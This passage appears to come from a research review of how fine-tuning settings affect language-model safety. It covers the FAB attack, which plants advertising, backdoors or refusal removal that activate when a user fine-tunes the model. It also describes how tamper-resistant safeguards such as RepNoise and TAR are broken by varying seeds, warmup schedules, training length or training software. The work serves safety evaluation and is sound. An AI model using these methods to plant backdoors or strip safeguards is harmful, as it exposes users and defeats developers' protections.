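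Studies with a definite task give some support to the view that harmless fine-tuning itself weakens safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than harmful data did. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. Such studies can measure task accuracy properly, but they don't necessarily search for settings that reach it more safely. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) measures accuracy on sentiment classification, mathematics and code, but uses a single fixed configuration for all three tasks and all three models.

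### Is there a reason to expect a trade-off?

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the gradient that would improve the task with the gradient that would preserve safety, and finds that they point in conflicting directions. A short calculation shows what this would mean for the learning rate. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $s$ the gradient of a loss that measures safety. One small step of plain gradient descent lowers the task loss by about $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$. If the gradients conflict, $g \cdot s$ is negative, and the same step raises the safety loss by about $-\eta\, g \cdot s$. The damage per unit of learning is

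$$\frac{-\eta\, g \cdot s}{\eta \lVert g \rVert^2} = \frac{-\,g \cdot s}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

In this approximation, the learning rate cancels out, so a lower rate protects safety only because the model learns less. Training for longer at the lower rate brings the damage back.

However, the approximation leaves out noise, and a gentler configuration could reduce the damage that noise does. Each batch gives an imperfect estimate of the gradient, and the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the batch size $B$. Where the safety loss curves steeply upwards, these random errors add damage of order $\eta^2/B$ per step. Learning per step is of order $\eta$, so the damage per unit of learning is of order $\eta/B$. A lower learning rate or a larger batch therefore reduces the damage for the same amount of learning. AdamW rescales the gradients, so these proportions won't be exact for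 real runs.

The results of Kim and colleagues fit the second mechanism fairly well. They found that the loss on harmful prompts has a narrower and steeper valley around the original weights than the loss on harmless ones. As they added random noise to the weights, without any training, refusals disappeared while MT-Bench scores fell only slowly. Fine-tuned models that had moved further from their original weights also tended to be less safe. These observations do not rule out conflicting gradients, and both mechanisms may operate in the same run.

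Theoretical work has not settled the question. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how far safety and capability can be combined, but only for two strategies that already build safety into the fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, attribute the trade-off to training objectives that treat every example alike. Their method penalises departures from the original model more strongly when a separate critic predicts harm, and they report that it preserves refusals while remaining competitive on the task. If they are right, the trade-off can be avoided by changing the objective, but a user who only lowers the learning rate would not get the same benefit.

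### The effect of the data

With settings held fixed, different harmless datasets weaken safety by very different amounts. Kim and colleagues found that 18.46% of responses were unsafe after training on Alpaca, compared with 0.19%, or one in 520, after training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset. The MT-Bench score was also slightly higher with ORCA. The gap in unsafe responses is wider than the one between their default and tuned settings on Dolly, and they could not explain it. ORCA resembled a safety dataset a little more than Alpaca did, but the similarity was extremely low for both.

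Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, also found little damage from harmless data. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca and on questions about engineering, law and cybersecurity, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of only 2. They then used three automated attacks to try to make the models comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model and between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on these four datasets. Fine-tuning on two harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%.

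The small increases may not be real. The test used 80 prompts, so the largest increase for any single attack, five percentage points, amounts to four prompts. When the researchers put 400 harmful requests to the models directly, the rate rose from 17.00% to at most 17.75%, a difference of three prompts. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed, so the models had not lost their abilities, but that doesn't show how much engineering or law they had learned. Every run stopped when its training loss reached 1.3, so a model that started near that loss on a dataset would have had very little training on it.

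Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested the role of data by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuning it on its own answers with unchanged settings. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

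The control can't fully separate the two, because a model's own answers also give it less reason to change. If the answers $y$ are samples from the model's own probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is exactly zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The weights then change without a consistent direction. New content and large, consistent weight changes occur together, so the result is also compatible with Kim and colleagues' account. But it does show that a learning rate's effect on safety depends on the data.

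### Seeds, epochs and sampling temperature

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how stable such measurements are. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal numbers of Dolly and Alpaca examples, using LoRA at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. For each pairing of model and dataset, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of $2 \times 2 \times 5 \times 5 = 100$ checkpoints. The control with the model's own answers added 50 more. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and scored it by the share it fulfilled.

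The score varied most for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. That is a difference of about 40 requests between runs with identical hyperparameters. Part of the difference came from sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, only the training seed could change the score, but at 0.7 the randomness of the answers could change it too. The higher temperature raised Llama's average score slightly, but scores from different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. It had no discernible effect on Mistral.

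However, fine-tuning on the original answers raised the score substantially for both models and both datasets with every seed. Seed noise of this size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar safeguards, but it can't explain the damage from fine-tuning.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions, which have had no post-training. If the experiments started from those versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions at all rather than losing their refusals.

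Findings on the number of epochs conflict:

- Qi and colleagues found that more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily increase harm, and suggested that overfitting makes the model worse at giving harmful answers too.
- Lyu and colleagues, whose 2024 study Fraser and colleagues cite, saw harm generally increase with further epochs.
- Fraser and colleagues themselves saw it either increase or stay at its raised level.
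- Kim and colleagues found that it stayed high at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but fell from 15.56% to 8.56% at $2 \times 10^{-5}$.
- Pandey and colleagues saw it fluctuate over 500 steps without a consistent trend.

Differences in scoring may explain some of this. The 2023 harmfulness rate counts only the most harmful answers, so it can fall when an overfitted model complies but answers poorly, while a score that counts every fulfilled request would stay high. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate also matters. If so, no general rule about epochs will hold.

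No simple rule holds for batch size either. Guan and colleagues trained on 100 Dolly examples that they had selected as unusual, which did far more damage than random ones. Harm rose with the learning rate and levelled off above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so they suggest a conservative rate as a simple precaution. But when they tried batch sizes from 2 to 40, harm peaked between 10 and 20, even though a batch size of 2 gives the noisiest gradients and the most updates. When they mixed a few of these examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches did more harm, as the noise account predicts. The mixture is closer to practice because, as the researchers point out, nobody would fine-tune a useful model on 100 examples.

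### How ordinary are the aggressive settings?

The settings that this literature calls aggressive are common defaults, so the warning about harmless fine-tuning is relevant to ordinary developers. The learning rate that Qi and colleagues considered too high, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, is the default in Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. On a single processor, that trainer's default batch size is also smaller than any they tried on Alpaca. A beginner who fully fine-tunes a chat model with these defaults gets the kind of configuration that did the most damage in their experiments.

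Users who tune for task performance may not preserve safety much better. Going by the Baseten sweep, they would pick a learning rate slightly above Meta's and a small batch, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues recommend for safety. Settings that Kim and colleagues consider poor can therefore give good task performance.

Most of the evidence on LoRA comes from low learning rates. Kim and colleagues found that LoRA preserved refusals much better than default full fine-tuning, with 3.72% unsafe responses on the plain requests. Fraser and colleagues, Pandey and colleagues and *Unforgotten Safety* trained adapters at learning rates between $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, far below the best rate in the Baseten sweep, so their results could understate the damage for people who tune their adapters well.

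For customers of commercial services, the safety of a fine-tuned model depends as much on the provider as on the settings. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets, and it became safer on average, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had become less safe in 2023. The job log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the company released the model to them, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added other safeguards to its fine-tuning process. They could not see the training method, so they could not tell what effect the fine-tuning itself had.

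## Do attacks triggered by a user's own fine-tuning work under other settings?

An attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it on harmless data, and then shows harmful behaviour the attacker planted. The user picks both the data and the configuration, so the size of the threat depends on how many people use settings under which the attack works.

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such an attack, called FAB, on open-weight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They reran one version of it under ten configurations and concluded that it is robust to the user's choices, but their results only partly support that conclusion.

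### Results with the main settings

Gloaguen and colleagues imitated an unsuspecting user by fully fine-tuning the compromised models for 2,000 steps. They used AdamW, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with linear decay and no warmup. The data came from Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) or PubMedQA (questions about medical research).

The most dangerous version of the attack makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 3.1% of them before fine-tuning and with 55.5% to 94.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning also made the clean model less safe, raising its compliance from 4.4% to as much as 42.7%, as expected from the earlier work on harmless fine-tuning. The attack therefore accounts only for the difference between the two models, which was at least 44 percentage points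 on every dataset.

Another version makes a model refuse harmless requests. It was the weakest, reaching 25.2% and 21.7% on two models after training on mathematics and staying below 9% on the other datasets.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested robustness with an attack that makes the model insert advertising after fine-tuning. They measured how often it used the phrase "McDonald" in its answers to 1,500 ordinary prompts. Clean models did so in less than 0.3% of answers, so nearly all of the effect comes from the attack. The attack failed when the fine-tuning dataset was Alpaca, with rates of at most 0.6% in both models tested. They explain that Alpaca directly counteracts the planted behaviour because its examples show ordinary answers to general requests.

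### The robustness table

To test robustness, the researchers attacked Llama-3.2-1B, changed one of the user's settings at a time, and repeated each run five times. They left out Alpaca because the attack had already failed on it. The table gives the average share of answers that contained the phrase.

| User's configuration | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
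| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Linear decay with warmup | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Cosine decay with warmup | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SGD (plain gradient descent) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

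Only 9 of the 30 distinct results exceed 10%, and three of those nine come from the main settings, which gave the highest rate on every dataset. The attack looks more robust in the published table because the table repeats the main-settings results for each of the five choices the researchers varied, so 21 of its 42 results exceed 10%.

The paper claims that the attack is highly robust, especially to the number of steps, the use of LoRA, the learning rate, the schedule and the seed. It concludes that the attack works in "most realistic finetuning configurations". The claim about the learning rate is the hardest to accept, because doubling the rate cut the attack's success rate on PubMedQA from 43.6% to 0.6%, and dividing it by five cut success to 4.8%.

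The claim looks stronger with a lower threshold for success. In their main results, Gloaguen and colleagues highlight an attack as successful if its rate is at least twice the clean model's. The clean Llama model scored 0.0% on these three datasets, so all 30 results would count as successes. With a threshold of 2%, 19 would. Low rates can also matter because they are harder to notice. If 3.2% of answers contain an advert, a user who reads 20 answers has about an even chance of seeing no adverts ($0.968^{20} \approx 0.52$). At 43.6%, the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 100,000.

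The researchers attribute most of the robustness to one component of the attack, since success rates were on average 2.5 times higher with it than without it. But the component made little difference when the user fine-tuned with LoRA or a low learning rate. Averaged over the three datasets, it raised the success rate from 3.8% to 4.2% with LoRA and from 2.6% to 3.0% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate was 2.4% with or without it.

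The evidence on seeds is better, with a standard deviation of at most 3.8 percentage points across the five repetitions. That figure may still leave out differences between compromised models. In another experiment, a model compromised in a separate run of the attack reached 53.3%, 19.1% and 42.0% on the same three datasets with the main user settings. The 42.0% is 16 points above the average in the robustness table.

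Results also varied more with distillation, where the researchers trained the compromised model to match another model's token probabilities. The attack's average success rate on mathematics prompts was 17.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, so a single run could have made the attack look either strong or ineffective.

### The case for taking the attack seriously

A real user could easily end up with the main settings, because they are close to the defaults of Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. The learning rate, schedule and optimiser are the same, and the trainer's default batch size of eight per device gives a batch of 32 on four devices. The 2,000 steps cover 64,000 sequences, which is about three epochs of CodeAlpaca's roughly 20,000 examples if each sequence holds one example. Three epochs is also the trainer's default.

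An attacker also doesn't need to reach every user. Gloaguen and colleagues borrowed most of their variations from tests of safeguards, but they point out that failing under some settings matters less for an attack than for a safeguard. In the notation used earlier, with the attack's success rate as $R(c)$, the share of users affected is

$$\sum_{c\,:\,R(c)\,\geq\,\tau} w(c).$$

If 10,000 people fine-tuned a compromised model and only 5% used settings and data that trigger the behaviour, the attacker would still reach 500 people. This argument is sound, but it supports the weaker claim that the attack can reach some users, not that it works for most of them.

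The robustness table may also understate the danger. It covers advertising on Llama-3.2-1B, where the effect was fairly weak. With the main settings, the CodeAlpaca result was 11.3% for Llama and 47.2% for Phi-2, another small model. The version that removes refusals worked on all four datasets, including Alpaca, but the researchers did not test it under other learning rates, optimisers or schedules.

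### What the main settings represent

The attack may have worked best under the main settings in every column because the researchers developed it against them. They write that its effectiveness depends on carefully chosen parameters, but they don't say which user configuration they chose them for. If it was the main one, the top row of the table is like a score on training data, and the other nine rows better indicate how the attack would do against a user whose settings the attacker doesn't know. A real attacker could also tune the attack to a popular default, in which case the most important unknown would be what share of users keep that default.

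That share could be small even among people who use defaults. Hugging Face's trainer for fine-tuning on example answers defaults to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, Meta's recipe for Llama 2 uses the same rate, and the best rate for full fine-tuning in the Baseten sweep was $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Success on PubMedQA rises about ninefold between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the researchers tested nothing in between, so the table doesn't show how well the attack works at two of the most plausible learning rates.

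Before attacking Llama-3.2-1B, they had to teach the base model to follow instructions, which is an ordinary fine-tuning job. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Adafactor, and cosine decay with 200 steps of warmup. All three choices differ from their simulated user's, and each reduced the attack's success when they tested it separately. They did not test the three together.

### What the low scores can show

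As in the studies of harmless fine-tuning, a low score means little unless the run also taught the model its task.

SGD is the clearest case. The design implies that it ran at the main learning rate, which is far too low for it. AdamW moves each of a model's $d$ weights by up to about $\eta$ per step, so the length of its update can approach $\eta\sqrt{d}$. The length of an SGD update is $\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert$. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.2 billion weights, so for a gradient of length 1 the ratio is

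$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert} \approx \frac{\sqrt{1.2 \times 10^9}}{1} \approx 35{,}000.$$

After fine-tuning with SGD, the attack's success rate was 0.4% on all three datasets, compared with 0.3% for the compromised model before any fine-tuning. We would expect this from a model that has barely changed, so we can learn almost nothing from it about users who train with SGD properly.

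The LoRA result has a milder form of the same problem. LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) its best rate on a text classifier was again ten times as high. Switching to LoRA at the same rate is therefore a bit like cutting the rate for full fine-tuning tenfold. The FAB results fit this comparison on two of the three datasets. LoRA at the main rate gave 0.2% on CodeAlpaca and 3.6% on OpenMathInstruct, while full fine-tuning at a tenth of that rate gave 0.4% and 3.5%. On PubMedQA, LoRA gave 8.8%, clearly higher than the 3.2% from full fine-tuning at the lower rate.

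Whether $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is too low for LoRA depends on the model and task. It was the best rate for the classifier's adapter, but in *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LoRA on Llama-2-7B reached an average accuracy of 77.6% near $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and only 66.2% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Gloaguen and colleagues give neither the rank nor $\alpha$ for their adapters, so readers can't work out how large the updates were. The attack might work much better against a user who tunes LoRA well.

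Changing one setting at a time also leaves out combinations that users would naturally choose. Someone who lowers the learning rate may train for longer to compensate. With linear decay from $\eta$ to zero over $N$ steps, the learning rates add up to about $\eta N/2$, a rough measure of how far AdamW could move each weight:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-5} \times 2{,}000}{2} = 0.05, \qquad \frac{10^{-5} \times 2{,}000}{2} = 0.01, \qquad \frac{10^{-5} \times 10{,}000}{2} = 0.05.$$

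The run at $10^{-5}$ thus had a fifth of the main run's total. It would have needed 10,000 steps to match it, but the researchers tried that many only at the main rate. Varying rate and length together could have shown whether a low rate prevents the behaviour or only delays it.

Total movement alone can't explain the failure at $10^{-4}$, and the size of individual steps seems to matter too. The total at $10^{-4}$ is 0.1, which is more than the main run's but less than the 0.25 of the 10,000-step run, which still produced the phrase in 31.1% of answers on PubMedQA. The warmup results also suggest that step size matters, since smaller early steps cut success by more than half on PubMedQA and to about 1% on CodeAlpaca.

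The warmup runs are probably the most useful test of the attack, because warmup is common and there is little reason to think it stopped the model from learning. They suggest that, outside the exact default settings, the attack still works on medical and mathematical data, at less than 60% of its original strength, but hardly works on programming data.

### Did the simulated user learn the task?

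Gloaguen and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their main settings are realistic. They report "consistently converging losses", although none of the appendix's 32 figures of attack success during training has a matching plot of the loss. They also fine-tuned the four clean models and measured each on a benchmark related to the dataset. The scores changed by these numbers of points:

| Clean model | Alpaca: TruthfulQA | CodeAlpaca: HumanEval | OpenMathInstruct: GSM8K | PubMedQA: own test set |
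|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned on Alpaca | −0.1 | −6.7 | +16.1 | +1.2 |
| Phi-2, tuned on Alpaca | +2.3 | −6.1 | −5.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +2.8 | −19.5 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +2.0 | −21.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The researchers conclude that the settings are representative of real use because fine-tuning changes the models, but 9 of the 16 scores fell. Training on programming data made every model worse at programming, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score fell by more than half, from 36.0 to 16.5. A user who wanted a better coding assistant would probably not deploy that model. The data may explain the decline better than the settings do, since CodeAlpaca's answers could be worse than what the models already produced. A run on the same data at a lower learning rate would help show which is responsible.

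The first row here is the model in the robustness table. Fine-tuning a clean version of it on OpenMathInstruct tripled its mathematics score from 7.9 to 24.0, so the attack's 26.1% success rate on that dataset comes from a run similar to one that clearly taught the task. The highest success rate, 43.6%, came from PubMedQA, where the clean model gained only 1.2 points. That is six more correct answers on a test of 500 questions, which could be chance.

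There are no such scores for the other nine configurations, which makes their attack success rates hard to interpret. For example, the attack had a success rate of 0.2% in the run at $10^{-4}$. This would show that a competent user can escape the attack by accident if the run learned mathematics as well as the main run did, but it would be of little interest if the run damaged the model.

### Other attacks and other data

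Later evidence shows that the user's data can matter as much as the settings. The attack in *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) targets users who compress a model or merge it with another, and was not designed to target fine-tuning. The paper also reports a test in which the compromised Llama-3.1-8B was fully fine-tuned using AdamW with a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$, no warmup and a batch size of 32.

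In one version, the planted behaviour was again an advertising phrase. In the other, it was a backdoor that made the model answer in Chinese only when the prompt contained a secret trigger.

| Step | Advertising, CodeAlpaca | Advertising, WikiText | Backdoor, CodeAlpaca | Backdoor, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 71% | 5% | 93% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 14% | 94% |
| 400 | 0% | 69% | 0% | 95% |
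| 1,500 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 88% |

With identical settings, fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated both behaviours within 100 steps, whereas fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca never activated the advertising and activated the backdoor only weakly and briefly. Testing only one of these datasets would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other. Users who want a chat model are more likely to train on example answers, like those in CodeAlpaca, than on encyclopedia articles, so the CodeAlpaca result may be closer to common practice. Zhan and colleagues leave open which kinds of data trigger the attack.

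FAB mostly failed at the learning rate used in this experiment. After 100 steps at a constant $10^{-5}$, the learning rates add up to 0.001, a fiftieth of the total in FAB's main run. A low learning rate that seems to protect users from one attack may therefore not protect them from another, though the models and datasets also differ.

Two opposing effects could explain much of this. Disturbing the weights may bring out the planted behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues found that rounding a compromised model's weights to 4 bits, without any training, produced the advertising phrase in 91.8% of answers. Learning ordinary answers from the user's data may suppress the behaviour, and Alpaca and CodeAlpaca contain such answers while WikiText does not. A moderate learning rate might then be the most dangerous, because it disturbs the weights but the model doesn't learn enough to suppress the behaviour.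 This explanation fits less well with the result at $10^{-4}$, where FAB's success rate stayed below 4% at every point measured, because the suppression would have had to work almost immediately.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that FAB's success drops when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour, and says it is unclear how far the attack generalises. Other attacks may depend less on the user's choices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, report that fine-tuning reliably strengthened their planted backdoor across diverse datasets and fine-tuning strategies. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied a different kind of attack, which uses a public model to find prompts that also break the refusals of its fine-tuned versions. They found that its success was largely stable across learning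 rates and numbers of epochs.

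## Do safeguards that survive one fine-tuning test survive others?

Safeguards that survive one fine-tuning test usually don't survive others. Researchers have broken several that passed their developers' tests, often just by repeating the test with new seeds, changing the schedule or training for longer. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has worked better, although the developers tested this approach at only one learning rate.

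### What a durable safeguard has to withstand

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor conversations, filter answers or withdraw access, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Qi and colleagues call such a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder than usual. An attacker chooses the training settings after the developer has fixed the defence, so the claim that a safeguard can't be removed has to hold for any settings the attacker might choose.

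They re-examined two safeguards. The first, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they noted that high learning rates could break the defence.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to keep a model from providing knowledge useful for weapons. TAR first scrambles the model's activations on texts about the dangerous subject. It then simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

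### Five seeds

Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results using the developers' models, code, data and hyperparameters. However, the RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run ended the same way. Qi and colleagues then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

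TAR also proved less robust than its developers had reported. They had found that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The developers' figures were within the range they observed, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

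The published numbers were therefore correct, but each came from a single run of a process with widely varying outcomes. This matters more for a worst-case claim than for an average, because an attacker can keep the best run. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, this is about 83%. A developer who tried such an attack once would have a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold.

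The training software also affected the results. Both sets of developers had written their own training programs. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's trainer with the same hyperparameters, the attacks became more reliable, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original tests were therefore easier for the safeguards to withstand than attacks run with the software an attacker would most likely use.

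TAR's developers had themselves found that LoRA largely defeats it, but their main result was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. Such an average can hide a complete failure against a few attacks. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the mean would be 27.5%, only slightly above guessing.

An early version of TAR failed even without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the biology questions with the standard prompt, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers. The developers fixed this in a second version, the version that the five-seed test broke.

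### Unstable training that looked like protection

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attack in which the loss never fell below 7 nats in 1,000 steps. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, so it can barely predict the text. The paper presents this as a sign that its method, TAR, worked, because TAR trains the model to become as uncertain as possible after an attack.

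Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradients for two attacks that often failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss shot up. The researchers suspected that the first updates had damaged the model so badly that it couldn't learn. When they changed the schedule to make the early updates smaller, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the model consistently regained most of its accuracy. The original test had measured whether training stayed stable under particular schedules, which an attacker can change.

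A large gradient is probably not the whole explanation, because AdamW rescales the gradients. Steepness may matter more. Suppose that the loss along some direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $L$ is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta L x_k = (1 - \eta L)\,x_k,$$

so the distance grows at every step if $\eta > 2/L$. A defence that increases $L$ makes training diverge at a learning rate that would suit an ordinary model, but training still works with small enough steps.

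A learning rate can also be too low to test a safeguard properly. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked several defences at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after 510 steps was 31% with TAR and 47% with RepNoise. At the next rate, five times higher, accuracy exceeded 60% with both defences, after about 126 steps for TAR and 40 for RepNoise. A researcher who had used only the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR was durable.

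Qi and colleagues also found that both models regained much of the suppressed behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data. For TAR, they used text from the set that its developers had wanted the model to remember. This text shouldn't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so the model probably still had it. For RepNoise, they used a small set of harmless examples of kinds already known to weaken refusals, so that result doesn't show how often ordinary users would undo the defence by accident.

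### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed the length of the attack. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two strategies. Most defences try to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour. The others let it learn but are designed to ruin its general abilities, so that it is useless to the attacker. All fifteen are built around a limited range of attacks, represented, for example, by a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues predicted that long enough training would take the model outside each defence's range.

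They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at three learning rates:

$$6 \times 4 \times 3 = 72 \text{ runs}.$$

In each run, the researchers fine-tuned the model for three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for a harmful request.

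Harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three epochs. The defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less impressive than it sounds, because any increase counted and the smallest was only 0.022. Some of the runs also damaged the model. Four cases at the highest learning rate show how much the outcomes differed:

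| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never exceeded 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed, since the attacker's final model was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to destroy a model's abilities under attack, but Zephyr lost only about an eighth of its score. VAA arguably succeeded on Qwen3, whose final capability was near chance. It also kept Zephyr's harmfulness low at all three learning rates, but it made the model much less capable even before any attack, with a capability score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

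Zloczower and colleagues used only one seed per run. Given the results for RepNoise and TAR, this makes small differences between individual defences hard to trust, though seed noise is unlikely to explain an average rise of 0.372. They also used only one harmful dataset and tested no defence of RepNoise's type, and they note that VAA might still fail on Zephyr under a longer attack.

### Searching over configurations

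A test at fixed hyperparameters can overstate how well a defence works if the defence only changes which settings are best for the attacker. Suppose an attack on an ordinary model works best at one learning rate, and a defence lowers the best rate to a third of that. A test at the old rate would show strong protection even if the attacker could do just as well at the new one.

TamperBench deals with this by searching for hyperparameters separately for each pair of model and attack. Hossain and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. The search varies the learning rate, the number of steps, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. It also limits how much capability the model can lose. Without that limit, the most harmful configuration for one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model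 that degraded might comply with every request but give little useful help.

They evaluated 21 models, including five with defences released by other researchers. For every model, at least one attack within the limit raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. They also implemented seven defences and applied each to three models. On both chat models, four of the seven left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

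The TAR model that its developers released did somewhat better. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, although TAR had already reduced its MMLU-Pro score by more than half. The size of the benefit depends on the judge. With a second version of StrongREJECT, the released model averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

Even these results may overstate TAR's resistance. A search tests only the settings it varies, and this one doesn't include the gentler start to training that made attacks on TAR reliable for Qi and colleagues.

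### How large an attack is large enough?

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest attacks in ten earlier studies that tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge by fine-tuning. Each study's longest run had between 8 and 3,000 steps, and its largest dataset had between 2 and 54,258 different examples. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps and 80,000 examples.

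They warn that such figures are hard to compare because the models, data, text lengths, batch sizes and other hyperparameters all differ. The number of steps can be especially misleading. The 3,000-step attack by Łucki and colleagues used one example per step. Qi and colleagues ran only 1,000 steps but used up to 64 examples in each, which makes up to 64,000 examples in total, about 21 times as many. The comparison also lists the longest attack that each study tried, not how much training it took to break the safeguard. It gives a maximum of 500 steps for TAR's original paper, although that paper includes an attack of 1,000 steps.

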